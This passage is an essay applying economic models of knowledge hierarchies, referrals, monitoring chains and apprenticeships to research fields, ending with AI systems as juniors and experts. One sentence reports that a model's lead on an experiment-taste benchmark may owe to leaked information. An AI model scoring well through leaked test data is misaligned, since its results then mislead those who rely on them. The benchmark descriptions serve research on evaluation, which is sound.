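| Fellow gives wrong answers about the 5 patients beyond the fellow's knowledge, and residents believe them | 200 minutes | 95 | 100 |

Unnecessary referrals harm no patient directly, but they take up the fellow's time, so one fellow can support only 20 residents instead of 30. The other mistakes save expert time, because some questions never reach the person who could answer them. The ward's own records would look best when residents believed the fellow's wrong answers, because every patient would appear to be cured and the experts would have time to spare.

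Patients who are still ill usually come back, so a hospital finds out about many of these mistakes. Where mistakes don't resurface on their own, juniors have to test the answers they get. Suppose their test catches 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 10% of right ones. If the expert is right 75% of the time, about 7% of the answers that juniors accept are wrong. If the expert is right only 20% of the time and never admits to being stuck, 47% of the accepted answers are wrong, even with the same test. When most problems are exceptions, juniors therefore need either better tests or experts who admit when they don't know.

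### Why people keep problems they should pass on

Some referral errors are deliberate. *Referrals* (Garicano and Santos, 2004) studies people who lose income when they pass a problem on, such as a lawyer who takes on a client and then realises that a more skilled lawyer should handle the case. Only the lawyer who has studied the case knows what it is worth. Skill makes more difference in valuable cases, so the first lawyer should refer those to the specialist and keep the small ones.

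The simplest arrangement would be a fixed fee for each referral. Suppose half of a junior lawyer's cases are small and half are large, and the specialist could earn $10,000 from other work in the time one case takes.

| | Earnings if the junior keeps it | Earnings if the specialist takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Small case | $20,000 | $22,000 |
| Large case | $50,000 | $90,000 |

The junior won't give up a large case for less than $50,000, but would hand over small cases for that fee too. The specialist would then earn $56,000 from the average case, or $46,000 after allowing for the other work given up to take it, and so won't pay $50,000. At any lower fee, the specialist would get only small cases. The junior therefore keeps every case, and each large one produces $30,000 less than it could, even after counting the specialist's time.

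Garicano and Santos prove that no fixed price gives the right referrals when cases go from less skilled people to more skilled ones. A fixed price does work in the other direction, because specialists want to keep the valuable cases and pass down the rest, which is also efficient.

The junior could ask for 60% of whatever the case earns. That is worth $54,000 on a large case and $13,200 on a small one, so the junior would refer the large cases and keep the small ones. But the specialist would keep only 40 cents of each extra dollar, so they would put less work into the case. If the case earns little, the specialist can also blame the junior for sending a poor one. In the model, this problem gets worse as the best cases become more valuable, until juniors stop referring them, even though those are the cases where the specialist would add the most.

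A partnership can do better because its members agree in advance how to share the income from all their cases, including those they keep, so each has less to gain from hoarding a good one. But they also have less reason to work hard on ordinary cases. One common formula in law firms gives partners 60% of the income for work done, 30% for bringing in business and 10% as a profit credit.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen shows how hard it is to get the shares right. Its auditors and consultants originally divided their income equally, so auditors readily passed on consulting work they came across, but consultants had little to gain from working harder. From 1988 each side kept its own income, except that the more profitable side gave the other 15%. Auditors began to keep consulting jobs for themselves, and in 1998 the consultants went to arbitration to split the firm. This fits the theory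 well, but it is one case. Garicano and Santos also cite records of New York injury lawyers, which confirm that lawyers share fees for referrals but don't show whether they refer too few cases.

Sometimes juniors should pass everything up. In one of Garicano and Santos's numerical examples, a junior produces 90% of what an expert would with the same effort. The best contract lets juniors hand over every case if fewer than 48% of cases are ordinary. A partnership is best between 48% and 93%, and above 93% juniors should keep everything. Unnecessary referrals do less harm when juniors have few ordinary cases to refer.

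Garicano and Santos assume that everyone knows how skilled the expert is. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg describe work by Fuchs, Garicano and Rayo in which experts can exaggerate what they know. A fee for each answer then attracts people of middling knowledge, who ought to work alone. Suppose a real expert can answer 75% of questions and a pretender 20%. If both charge $50 a question, they earn the same. If they must instead buy each problem for $50, and a solution is worth $100, the expert gains $25 on average and the pretender loses $30. But juniors could then sell hopeless problems at the same price, so part of what the expert pays them should depend on whether the problem gets solved.

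Such contracts work only if somebody can measure the results. An expert who owns a research project's output loses nothing by giving a wrong answer if nobody ever discovers the error.

### Sorting problems before anyone solves them

Much of this trouble disappears if people can tell what kind of problem they have. Garicano and Santos assume that only an expert can diagnose where a case belongs. But a client with a dispute about a ship can go straight to a maritime lawyer, and a family lawyer who meets this client has no reason to keep the case, because they can't handle it. Law firms in networks that cover different fields or countries normally refer clients to each other for free.

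Labels save little time on the cardiac ward, where they would spare the experts only 5 of their 25 questions. That saves 50 minutes per 100 patients, or 2.5 minutes per referred patient, so a label that takes 3 minutes to work out isn't worth having.

Labels are much more useful when experts know different things. Suppose a problem belongs to one of ten specialists, all equally likely, and each needs ten minutes to find out whether the problem is theirs. Without a label, finding the right specialist takes an average of 55 minutes of specialists' time. A correct label cuts this to 10 minutes, and even a label that is wrong one time in five cuts it to an average of 20.

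An organisation could also employ someone who only diagnoses problems and sends them on. Garicano and Santos note that this person would have no reason to keep cases that others should handle, so the most an organisation has to lose from bad referrals is the cost of one extra worker. Family doctors come close to this role, though they also treat simple cases.

Labels work only if their writers and readers give them the same meaning. In the three-problem example from Crémer, Garicano and Prat's work on codes, one problem makes up 80% of cases. With a two-word code that gives this problem its own word and has the other two share a vague one, a specialist needs 1.2 checks on average. If a second department mostly saw a different one of the three problems, it would also need 1.2 checks with its own two-word code. With the first department's code, it would need 1.9, because its most common problem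 would share the vague word with another.

A shared language makes it easier for departments to refer problems to each other, but it fits each department's own work less well. Alternatively, Crémer, Garicano and Prat suggest, departments can keep separate languages and employ a manager who translates. A field with several rival schools faces the same choice, and its translators need to understand at least two schools well enough to recognise when both are describing the same problem.

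### Ranking people by who can check their work

In Garicano's model, experts are at the top because they can solve rarer problems. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* describes a team in which rank depends on how easily the leader can check each person's work.

In this model, tasks lie along a line. Each task has an answer, A or B, and nearby tasks usually have the same answer. The leader knows the answer at one end of the line, which represents the leader's expertise. Everyone else can either work to find the answer to their own task or report a guess. The leader can't check these reports directly, so a person's pay depends on how their report compares with reports on other tasks.

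Suppose neighbouring tasks have the same answer 90% of the time, and the leader pays a bonus when two reports agree. Doing the work raises a person's chance of the bonus from 50% to 90%, so the bonus has to be 2.5 times the cost of the work, and average pay is 2.25 times that cost. If the leader directly checked someone three steps away, the answers would match only 76% of the time, and average pay would rise to 2.95 times the cost. A chain is cheaper. The leader checks the nearest person's report against what the leader already knows, then uses that report to check the next person's.

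These checks run only downward. If two people's pay depended on each other's reports, each would have good reason to work only if the other did, so both might guess instead. In a chain, the person nearest the leader has good reason to work whatever the others do, so that person's report is a reliable check on the next person's, and so on down. But the leader then has to ignore what people lower down could reveal about the work of those above them.

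The chain also affects what the team studies. A team learns most when its members work on different tasks, but their work is easier to check when the tasks are close to one another and to the leader's expertise. The team therefore explores too little. One remedy is to assign tasks in secret and occasionally give two people the same task or closely related ones, with a large bonus if they agree. Since nobody knows whether a colleague can check their work, the leader can let most people explore widely.

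No data support the theory yet, and it assumes away an obvious way to cheat. It assumes that people who don't work can only guess, but real juniors usually know what their leader believes and can collect the bonus by repeating it. The theory's ranking can also conflict with Garicano's, because the person who can solve the strangest problems may be the hardest to check. A research group that promotes people whose work its leader can easily judge could leave the difficult questions to people less able to answer them.

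### When the experts disagree

For much research, the only check on an expert is another expert. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often AI safety researchers agree about which experiments are worth doing. An AI model wrote 135 research proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, spending about six minutes on it, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

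Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterwards, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the pair who had held a separate discussion, and overall agreement was no better, at 49%. Agreement was 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, but these were less than a fifth of the total.

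Recordings of the discussions show some of the reasons researchers disagreed. In 28% of disagreements, somebody had misread the proposal, both researchers found it confusing, or it was unclear how far the proposal answered the question behind it. In another 9%, one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work. But more careful reading wouldn't settle the 44% in which the researchers expected different experimental results or weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently.

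Baig and colleagues then built a test for AI models from 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most others were close to chance. The models tended to favour whichever proposal best answered the question behind it, despite instructions not to focus on that. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers had talked to a colleague first.

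Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the differences between models may mean little.

Another benchmark, *TasteVal* (2026), compares AI systems' taste in experiments with that of human experts. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, leads on this benchmark. It also reports doubts about the benchmark and says that leaked information may have helped the model. Low scores on *TASTE* are hard to interpret too. The models may judge proposals poorly, or they may sometimes be right when the researchers are wrong. We can't tell, because the researchers judged the proposals without anyone carrying them out.

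An established field at least has a record of what its experts accepted. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, found that eleven leading models barely beat chance at judging research pitches in management. Models they trained further on journals' publication decisions outperformed both the leading models and human experts. But a model trained this way learns what editors publish, which may differ from what later proves correct.

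Agreement between experts does put a rough limit on how reliable they are. If one of two proposals really is better, and two equally good experts make independent mistakes, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²,

where a is how often each of them is right. We can use this to estimate a from the agreement rates in *TASTE*, and to calculate how often a majority of three such experts would be right.

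| How often two experts agree | How often each is right | How often a majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 62% | 68% |
| 68% | 80% | 90% |
| 77% | 87% | 95% |

These estimates are probably too high. Experts who trained together or read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, so they agree more often than their accuracy justifies.

A panel of three takes three times as much expert time, so a fellow who could support 30 residents alone could support only 10 on a panel. That may be worthwhile when experts are right 80% of the time, because a panel halves their errors, but it does little for experts who are right 62% of the time, even though they most need a second opinion.

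In Garicano's model, asking someone higher up can waste time but can't replace a right answer with a wrong one. But if experts are right 62% of the time, a junior who asks one can easily give up a right answer for a wrong one. A junior who asked two would get contradictory answers 47% of the time and have no good way to choose. The organisation can let the senior expert's view prevail, which at least lets the work continue. But it should record this as a decision about what to try next, so that other juniors don't build on it as if the problem were solved.

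Recording how confident the expert was would also help. In *TASTE*, preferences that researchers held with weak or medium confidence after discussion predicted other researchers' preferences no better than chance. If an expert answers a junior's question with only weak or medium confidence, the group should list the problem as open and, where it can, run a small experiment instead of asking another expert.

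## How a new field acquires its experts

A new field can't hire people who already know its rare problems, as a hospital can, because nobody knows them yet. In *Organizing Growth*, people start without experts when a new technology arrives, and add at most one layer of them per period. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg also work out why people join each layer and when they will switch to a better technology.

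### The first experts

If λ/c is 4, each person in the first period works alone, solving 75% of problems and dropping the other 25%. After subtracting the cost of learning, each person's output is equivalent to 0.40 solved problems an hour.

In the next period, some people offer to buy the dropped problems from juniors at a price p. (A firm would divide the work in the same way, so the price mainly keeps track of what an unsolved problem is worth.) A junior who knows the problems up to z then earns

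F(z) + (1 − F(z)) × p − cz.

An expert has time to hear 1/h problems an hour. One who can solve a share q of them earns

(q − p)/h − the cost of learning.

Everyone starts out identical, so people move into whichever job pays more until both pay the same. The first layer of experts forms if the price at which this happens is above zero. Juniors then get something for problems they used to throw away, so everybody is better off than before:

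earnings alone < earnings as a junior = earnings as an expert.

Suppose h is 0.3. An expert who got the dropped problems for free would earn 2.4 an hour, six times what people earn alone. This attracts more experts, who bid the price of a problem up to 0.55, where both jobs pay 0.60. Juniors also learn less than before, because they can now sell a problem instead of solving it.

Later layers form in the same way, from the problems that the existing experts drop.

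| Period | Layers of experts | Problems juniors solve | Problems nobody solves | Output per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 75% | 25% | 0.403 |
| 2 | 1 | 44% | 4% | 0.603 |
| 3 | 2 | 38% | 0.8% | 0.632 |
| 4 | 3 | 36% | 0.1% | 0.637 |

Each layer adds less than the one before, because it deals with rarer problems. Even an unlimited number of layers would raise output only to 0.639. As layers are added, the share of people who work as experts rises from zero to 14%, then 18%, then 19%, so a field has the most experts when it is improving most slowly. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg connect this with a finding by the economist Charles Jones that putting more people into research does not necessarily make an economy grow faster.

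Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg assume, rather than derive, that people must see which problems remain unsolved before they specialise in them, but the table suggests why this is reasonable. The second layer gets its work from the 4% of problems that the first experts leave unsolved. In the first period, someone specialising in those problems would have had to look for them among all the unsolved problems, and could have solved only about one in six of the ones they heard. They would also have had to guess what the first experts would choose to learn.

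A period in the model has no stated length. People work for only one period, which suggests that it lasts a generation. But the simulations mostly discount each period by about 13%, which would make a period about three years long at an annual discount rate of 5%.

### Starting again with a better approach

A field that keeps the same technology eventually stops improving. In the second half of *Organizing Growth*, people can work on a replacement while they use the old technology. Each period they can improve the best available alternative by a fraction ζ, at a cost proportional to ζ². Doubling the improvement in one period costs four times as much, so spreading the work over many periods costs less.

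The alternative technology produces nothing until people switch to it. When they do, the experts' knowledge of the old technology becomes useless, and so does the order in which people asked one another for help. Everyone works alone again, and the layers of the hierarchy form one at a time, as before.

Suppose a field with all its layers in place switches to an approach that is 20% better. With λ/c at 4, output per head falls from 0.64 to 0.48 in the first period, then rises to 0.72 once the first experts appear. To avoid the initial fall, the new approach would have to be 58% better. The required improvement is 16% when λ/c is 10, but when λ/c is 2.13 the new approach would have to be three times as good. People in unpredictable fields rely most on their experts, so they lose the most by starting again.

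Nobody in the model wants to switch alone, because a lone switcher would have no experts to ask. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg avoid this difficulty by letting everyone switch at the same time, but in a real field somebody has to go first.

The best time to switch maximises

V = [sum of β^ℓ × (w(ℓ) − ψζ(ℓ)²) from ℓ = 0 to L] / [1 − β^(L+1) × G].

β is the weight people give to the next period relative to this one, w(ℓ) is output per head with ℓ layers of experts, ψ sets the cost of working on the alternative, and G is how many times better the alternative has become by the time people switch to it. The top line is the value of using one technology until it has L layers of experts. The bottom line accounts for all the later technologies, each arriving L + 1 periods after the last and G times as productive. Waiting for one more layer adds a little to the top line but delays every later technology.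 In one simulation, people switch every 21 periods, putting little into the alternative just after a switch and more as the next switch approaches.

For people who discount the future, the best choice is sometimes never to switch to an alternative approach. In the simulations, this happens when answering a question takes a moderate amount of time. When answers take very long, an expert can support few juniors, so extra layers add little and people switch early. When answers take very little time, the first few layers bring nearly all the benefit, and people again switch early. At moderate times, each further layer adds enough to justify putting off the switch. Because the switch is always far away, nobody has a reason to work on the alternative. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg call the resulting stagnation "a choice of the country's ancestors", since the alternative is too undeveloped to be worth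 adopting by the time the old approach has almost nothing left to give.

The range of helping costs that leads to stagnation widens when people care less about the future or when those who develop a new technology capture less of its value. High learning costs can also cause stagnation. Lowering them always speeds up growth in the simulations, because people need fewer layers before they are ready to move on to a new technology.

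Much depends on the assumption that people work on the old and new approaches separately. In Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's August 2007 draft, the expertise people gain with one technology makes it easier for radical innovations to appear. The December version keeps the two kinds of work separate, but notes that if new technologies came out of ordinary work, easier communication would simply speed up growth. Kuhn's view was closer to the August draft, since he thought routine puzzle-solving turns up the anomalies that eventually overthrow a paradigm. Researchers who refine an existing approach may therefore be preparing its replacement, but only if they pay attention to results that don't fit.

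### Evidence from technology cycles

The best evidence in *Organizing Growth* comes from Rebecca Henderson's 1993 study of companies that made photolithographic equipment, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. Between 1962 and 1986, the industry went through five generations of machines, each with a different market leader.

| Generation | Leading firm | Share of sales | Same firm's share of the next generation |
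|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Cobilt | 44% | Under 1% |
| Proximity | Canon | 67% | 21% |
| Scanner | Perkin-Elmer | 78% | 10% |
| Step and repeat, first | GCA | 55% | 12% |
| Step and repeat, second | Nikon | 70% | |

We would expect this if expertise in one generation were of little use in the next. But established firms may also hesitate to undercut their own products, and the table shows who sold the machines, not what their engineers knew. Canon's 21% suggests that some of its expertise remained useful.

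The other evidence is weaker. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg show that the number of employees at six large technology companies, including IBM and Microsoft, grew quickly at first and then more slowly. But almost any company that survived and became large would show the same pattern. The average size of American manufacturing firms also seems to rise and fall with long cycles in output per hour. An earlier version of the paper identified only three such cycles since 1889, too few to rule out coincidence.

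The model also has just one product, so a new technology makes all existing knowledge obsolete. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg call this extreme. Cars ended the stagecoach industry, but most other firms survived.

### How juniors become experts

In *Organizing Growth*, people become experts by paying a learning cost, without anyone having to teach them. In Garicano's original model, juniors don't learn even from the answers they get. Real juniors do learn from experts. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues of software engineers at a large American company. Using office closures and a later return-to-office order, the study found that younger engineers got more feedback when they sat near experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code.

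*Learning, Career Paths, and the Distribution of Wages* (Caicedo, Lucas and Rossi-Hansberg, 2019) adds this kind of learning to a model of a hierarchy. People learn from others by chance, and as their knowledge grows they move up to positions with more subordinates. The model fits the way American earnings rise with experience, but its experts don't decide whether to teach.

Firms may have good reason not to pay for training. Garicano's essay *The AI Becker problem*, published in Silicon Continent, starts from the economist Gary Becker's point that firms are reluctant to pay for skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the person they have trained. Law firms avoid this problem by using juniors' work to cover the cost of their training. A firm can bill a new associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour while paying the associate much less.

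Garicano and Rayo (2017) worked out how an expert would run such an apprenticeship in *Relational knowledge transfers*. The junior has no money and can't be held to a promise to pay later. If the expert teaches everything at once, the junior becomes fully productive and leaves. Teaching quickly makes the junior's work more valuable, but it leaves the expert with less to offer the junior for staying.

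We can see the solution in a simple version. Suppose a fully trained person produces 1 unit a year, the expert keeps everything the junior produces during training, and both discount the future at a rate r. A junior who can already produce x could leave and earn x a year for good. One who stays until training ends at time T will earn 1 a year from then on. At time t, that prospect is worth as much as earning e^(−r(T − t)) a year starting now. The expert can therefore let the junior's output rise no faster than

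x(t) = e^(−r(T − t)),

or the junior will leave. Each year of training is then worth the same to the expert at the outset, e^(−rT), so the whole apprenticeship is worth

T × e^(−rT).

This is largest when T = 1/r. x is then 1/e at the start of training, or about 37% of what an expert produces. Garicano and Rayo call this the "1/e rule". The expert teaches the first 37% for free, and the junior works in exchange for the rest.

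If the discount rate r is 10% a year, the apprenticeship lasts ten years, and after five the junior can produce 61% of what an expert does. If the expert could have taught everything on the first day, the slow pace wastes about a quarter of the discounted value of the junior's lifetime output. More patient people have longer apprenticeships because they will work more years for a distant reward. An outside funder can remove the expert's reason to teach slowly by paying for the training, which is one argument for alignment fellowships.

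### When AI does the work that pays for training

AI can now do much of the work that juniors do in exchange for training. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) consider the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a junior who knows just enough to outperform AI. If this ratio is above e, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI and its length doesn't change. If the ratio is lower, the expert has less knowledge to sell and training gets shorter. Further progress in AI could then end apprenticeships.

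The simple version shows where this threshold comes from. An expert would like to start the junior at 1/e of full output. If AI alone can produce more than that, the junior has to start higher, and training lasts only

(1/r) × ln(ratio).

At a discount rate of 10%, the apprenticeship lasts seven years instead of ten if the ratio is 2, and less than two years if the ratio is 1.2.

AI can also raise the ratio by making trained people more productive. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species* (2026), Rayo describes the outcome as a race: "which one is growing faster—the floor or the ceiling?" If the floor rises faster, juniors could accept lower pay for some years after training, or governments could subsidise it, though somebody has to bear the cost. Rayo prefers that universities teach more general principles, so that graduates can already do more than AI alone when they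 start work.

Ide looks at who teaches whom. In his model juniors learn only by working beside an expert, and each ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. If every expert takes on n juniors, only one expert in n is needed to train the whole next generation, and juniors compete to work for the best. Suppose the share of experts who are at least k times as skilled as the weakest is k^(−1/θ), where a larger θ means more people far above the rest. The top 1/n of experts are then at least n^θ times as skilled as the weakest. Since only they have juniors, skill grows by a factor of

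n^θ

each generation. With θ at 0.5 and four juniors per expert, one expert in four is at least twice as skilled as the weakest, so skill doubles. With two juniors per expert it grows by 41%.

The span therefore determines how fast the best people's methods spread, as well as affecting current output. In one of Ide's examples, machines take over some of the juniors' tasks, and each expert needs 1.2 juniors instead of 1.7. Output rises by 68% at once, but growth falls from 30% to 10% a generation, and after three generations output is slightly below what it would have been without the machines. Every junior still has a job, but the best experts hire fewer of them, so some juniors learn from weaker experts and later pass on what they learned.

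The result can reverse if the machines save experts enough time to take on more projects, and therefore more juniors. Automating tasks from which juniors learn nothing does no harm, and experts with fewer juniors may teach each of them better.

According to Ide, one study found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. Garicano (2025) notes in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* that the fall came mainly from slower hiring, and that the adopters promoted more of their existing staff. Other results are mixed, and a Danish study found little effect on earnings. None of these studies show which experts the juniors who weren't hired ended up working with. The best evidence that it matters who they work with is that economists who finish their training when academic jobs are scarce start at lower-ranked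 institutions and go on to publish less.

AI might also affect which problems a field works on. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that AI narrows the range of ideas and works best within existing frameworks, so productivity may rise while major breakthroughs become rarer. *Organizing Growth* gives a reason to doubt this forecast, because in its model cheaper learning brings the next technology sooner.

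### Fields without a test of success

In *Organizing Growth*, everyone can tell when a problem with the new technology has been solved, because a solution produces visible output. Unsolved problems have a price because people know what a solution would be worth. Many problems in a preparadigmatic field have no such test of success.

We can extend the model to see how much this matters. Suppose everyone can recognise the solution to a common problem, but only a share v of the solutions that experts find to rarer ones, and that experts earn nothing from the others. An expert hears 1/h problems an hour, and a solution is worth v on average instead of 1. Even if juniors give away the problems they drop, becoming an expert pays better than working alone only if

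v > h.

If h is 0.3, people must be able to recognise at least 30% of the experts' solutions before anyone will specialise. If unfamiliar problems take twice as long to explain, the required share rises to 60%. A field with no good tests and hard-to-explain problems may therefore never develop a first layer of experts, even when solving its dropped problems would be valuable.

The opposite failure is also possible. If funders or employers pay for answers that merely sound right, people will be treated as experts whether or not they solve anything. A young field can then have senior researchers and juniors who bring them questions, but very little knowledge to share.

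Ide's result depends just as much on his assumption that outsiders can see how skilled an expert is, even if they can't see how the expert does it. If juniors chose their experts at random, the next generation would be no more skilled than the last, however many juniors each expert took on. AI safety researchers barely agree on which research proposals are better, so a junior in alignment will find it hard to pick the best mentor, and may copy a famous person's mistakes along with their methods. Growth in Ide's model comes from spreading skills that some people already have, so it fades if nobody is far ahead of the rest, which is likely when nobody has solved the hard problems.

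Garicano and Rayo's argument about apprenticeships carries over more easily, because it depends on how much more an expert can do than a newcomer. In a preparadigmatic field, a newcomer from a neighbouring field may already be able to do half of what the experts can. By the formula above, an expert could keep that person for about seven years instead of ten, and for less than two if the newcomer could already do five sixths. Because the experts have less to teach, they can expect less work in return, and juniors can leave sooner.

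The order in which experts appear should also hold in research. People can't sensibly specialise in a problem until they know that others have tried it and failed. In a market, the price of unsolved problems conveys this information, but researchers have to write it down. If they publish only their successes, they hide the problems they gave up on from people who might have specialised in them.

New fields also change approach more often than old ones, so they should be wary of building many layers around any single approach. The first layer brings most of the benefit, and every layer becomes obsolete at the next switch. In the *Organizing Growth* model, people who will eventually switch technologies start work on the next one as soon as they adopt the current one, though they put little into it at first. A research field could do the same by keeping a few people on rival approaches while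 the main one is still producing results.

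## AI systems as juniors and as experts

An organisation can use an AI system in a knowledge hierarchy as a junior, who attempts problems first, or as an expert, who answers questions from people who are stuck. Unlike a person, the system can be copied, so the organisation can run as many copies in either role as its computers can support.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds such a system to the two-layer model of 2004, in which each person can solve a fixed share z of problems. Each unit of computing power becomes one AI agent, which works exactly like a person who can solve a share zAI. All the agents are identical because firms would all rent the best system available.

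Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful, so there are more AI agents than people can work with, and human time is the scarce resource. The spare agents work alone and produce zAI each, so competition sets the rent of every agent at zAI.

### Basic and advanced AI

If the helping cost h is 0.5 and people's abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then without AI the least able 76% are juniors and the rest are experts. Ide and Talamàs call AI "basic" if it can solve as much as one of these juniors and "advanced" if it can solve as much as one of these experts.

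When basic AI arrives, the most able experts leave their human juniors and supervise AI agents, which cost less. The remaining human juniors still need help, so some former juniors become experts. Advanced AI has the opposite effect, as the least able people take their questions to AI and the weaker experts become juniors.

Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that, for technical or legal reasons, can only give advice. The table gives the results of their equations for basic AI that can solve 42.5% of problems and advanced AI that can solve 85%. Pay is measured in solved problems per unit of time.

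| | People who are experts | Pay of someone who can solve nothing | Pay of someone who can solve everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24% | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Basic AI that can work alone | 47% | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Advanced AI that can work alone | 15% | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Basic AI that only advises | 19% | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advanced AI that only advises | 2% | 0.85 | 1.24 |

The ablest person gains from AI that can work alone because it provides cheap juniors. Without AI, this person supports 8.5 of the best human juniors and pays each of them 0.81. With basic AI, the team shrinks to 3.5 agents, but each costs only 0.425. In general, an expert with AI juniors earns

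(z − zAI) / (h × (1 − zAI)),

which is 1/h for someone who can solve everything. Better agents let this person run a larger team, but they cost more to rent, and the two effects cancel out.

The least able people lose from basic AI because it competes with them and takes away their best experts. Advanced AI also competes with them, but it gives them a better expert than they had. The least able gain most from AI that only advises, since spare computing power then has no other use and its rent falls to zero. The ablest people do worse with this kind of AI because it can't work for them and may compete with them as an adviser. Total output is lower because some of the computing power sits idle.

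A person exactly as able as an AI that can work alone always earns less once that AI arrives. For example, a person who can solve 42.5% of problems earned 0.58 before basic AI arrived and 0.425 afterwards, the same as the rent for an AI agent.

In an earlier version of the paper, Ide and Talamàs (2024) also worked out that basic AI that can work alone makes firms smaller and less productive, and that advanced AI makes them larger and more productive. When AI only advises, human experts' teams grow in this example, because the juniors who ask the most questions now ask AI. With basic AI, the largest team a human expert supports rises from 8.5 juniors to about 10.

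These results have limits. If AI can solve every problem, the ablest people lose too. If computing power is abundant enough for AI agents to take on all the available work, everyone less able than AI becomes unemployed, and the ablest people specialise in the problems AI can't solve.

Ide and Talamàs reconcile two findings by distinguishing AI that works alone from AI that advises. In a customer support centre, an AI assistant that suggested replies helped the least skilled staff most. But after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, advertisements for junior office jobs fell while those for executives rose, as we would expect if firms were treating AI as a basic worker. The second finding is weaker evidence, since junior hiring could have fallen for other reasons.

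A more serious problem for research is that the AI agents in this model never give a wrong answer. They recognise every problem they can't solve and pass it to a person.

### The cost of checking AI answers

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, study AI that gives plausible but wrong answers. Their symbols differ from the ones used so far, and their h is an error rate, not the helping cost. They measure all times as fractions of the time a junior needs for one problem.

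| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| h | The chance that an AI answer is wrong | 0.2 |
| tc | The expert time it takes to answer a question (the helping cost of earlier sections) | 0.8 |
| tv | The expert time it takes to check an AI answer | 0.3 |
| r | The share of problems AI can attempt, starting with the easiest | Varies |
| x | The share of problems juniors can solve | The firm chooses |
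| w and k | Pay for time and for knowledge. Someone who can solve a share x earns w + kx²/2 | 0.25 and 0.8 |

Experts can solve everything, so they earn w + k/2. Without AI, the firm chooses x to minimise what it pays juniors for knowledge plus what it pays experts for their time:

kx²/2 + (w + k/2) × (1 − x) × tc.

The best choice is x = (k + 2w) × tc / (2k), which is 0.65 in the example. Each expert can then support 1/(0.35 × 0.8) = 3.6 juniors.

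Now suppose AI answers juniors' questions first. An expert checks each AI answer and, if it is wrong, answers the question personally. A question that AI can attempt therefore takes tv + h × tc = 0.46 of expert time instead of 0.8. Since help takes less expert time, the firm hires juniors who know less. Replacing tc with 0.46 in the formula for x gives 0.37. The span becomes

1 / [(1 − r) × tc + (r − x) × (tv + h × tc)].

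The first term is the time experts spend on questions AI can't attempt, and the second is the time they spend checking and correcting AI answers.

| | Problems juniors can solve | Experts per 100 juniors | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65% | 28 | 3.6 |
| AI can attempt 52% of problems | 37% | 45 | 2.2 |
| AI can attempt 70% | 37% | 39 | 2.6 |
| AI can attempt 90% | 37% | 32 | 3.1 |
| AI can attempt all of them | 37% | 29 | 3.5 |

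The firm adopts AI as soon as the AI can attempt slightly more than 51% of problems, and the span then drops suddenly by more than a third. At that point the AI can attempt fewer problems than the old juniors could solve by themselves. The firm's only gain is cheaper juniors, and it spends nearly all of that saving on more experts.

Further improvements in r don't change what juniors learn, because they only move questions from experts to AI. The span recovers, but with an error rate of 20% it never quite returns to 3.6, since experts still have to check every AI answer. At 10%, it would reach 3.8 once AI could attempt everything.

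In practice the fall would probably be slower. Juniors who can already solve 65% of problems would keep that knowledge after their employer buys an AI system, so the firm would have to wait for them to leave and hire less knowledgeable people in their place. The model also assumes that experts catch every error, which makes AI look more useful than it would be in work where errors are hard to spot.

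Xu and colleagues compare this with three other ways to use AI. The effect on juniors depends on which one the firm chooses.

| What AI does | Who deals with its errors | What juniors need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Does the easier work itself | Juniors | More than before |
| Helps juniors with their work | Experts | Less than before |
| Answers juniors' questions | Experts | Less than before |
| Helps experts answer questions | Experts | Less than before |

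In all four cases, the span can narrow at first and widen later as AI improves, but only AI that answers juniors' questions causes a sudden fall.

When AI does the easier work itself, juniors check its results and redo the wrong ones, so they must be able to solve everything that AI attempts. Suppose AI attempts 70% of problems and gets 20% of those attempts wrong. Suppose also that checking a result takes 40% of the time a junior would take to do the work, redoing it takes 80%, and an expert's answer takes 50%. For every 100 problems, a firm without AI needs 100 juniors who can each solve 41% of problems, and 30 experts. With AI, it needs 69 juniors who can each solve 70%, and 15 experts.

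This could explain why, in American data cited by Xu and colleagues, employment of people early in their careers fell by about 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, mainly where AI automates the work. But employment would also have fallen if firms had replaced juniors with AI without raising their hiring standards. To tell the difference, we would need to know whether the juniors they still hire are more knowledgeable than those they hired before.

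### AI agents that do research

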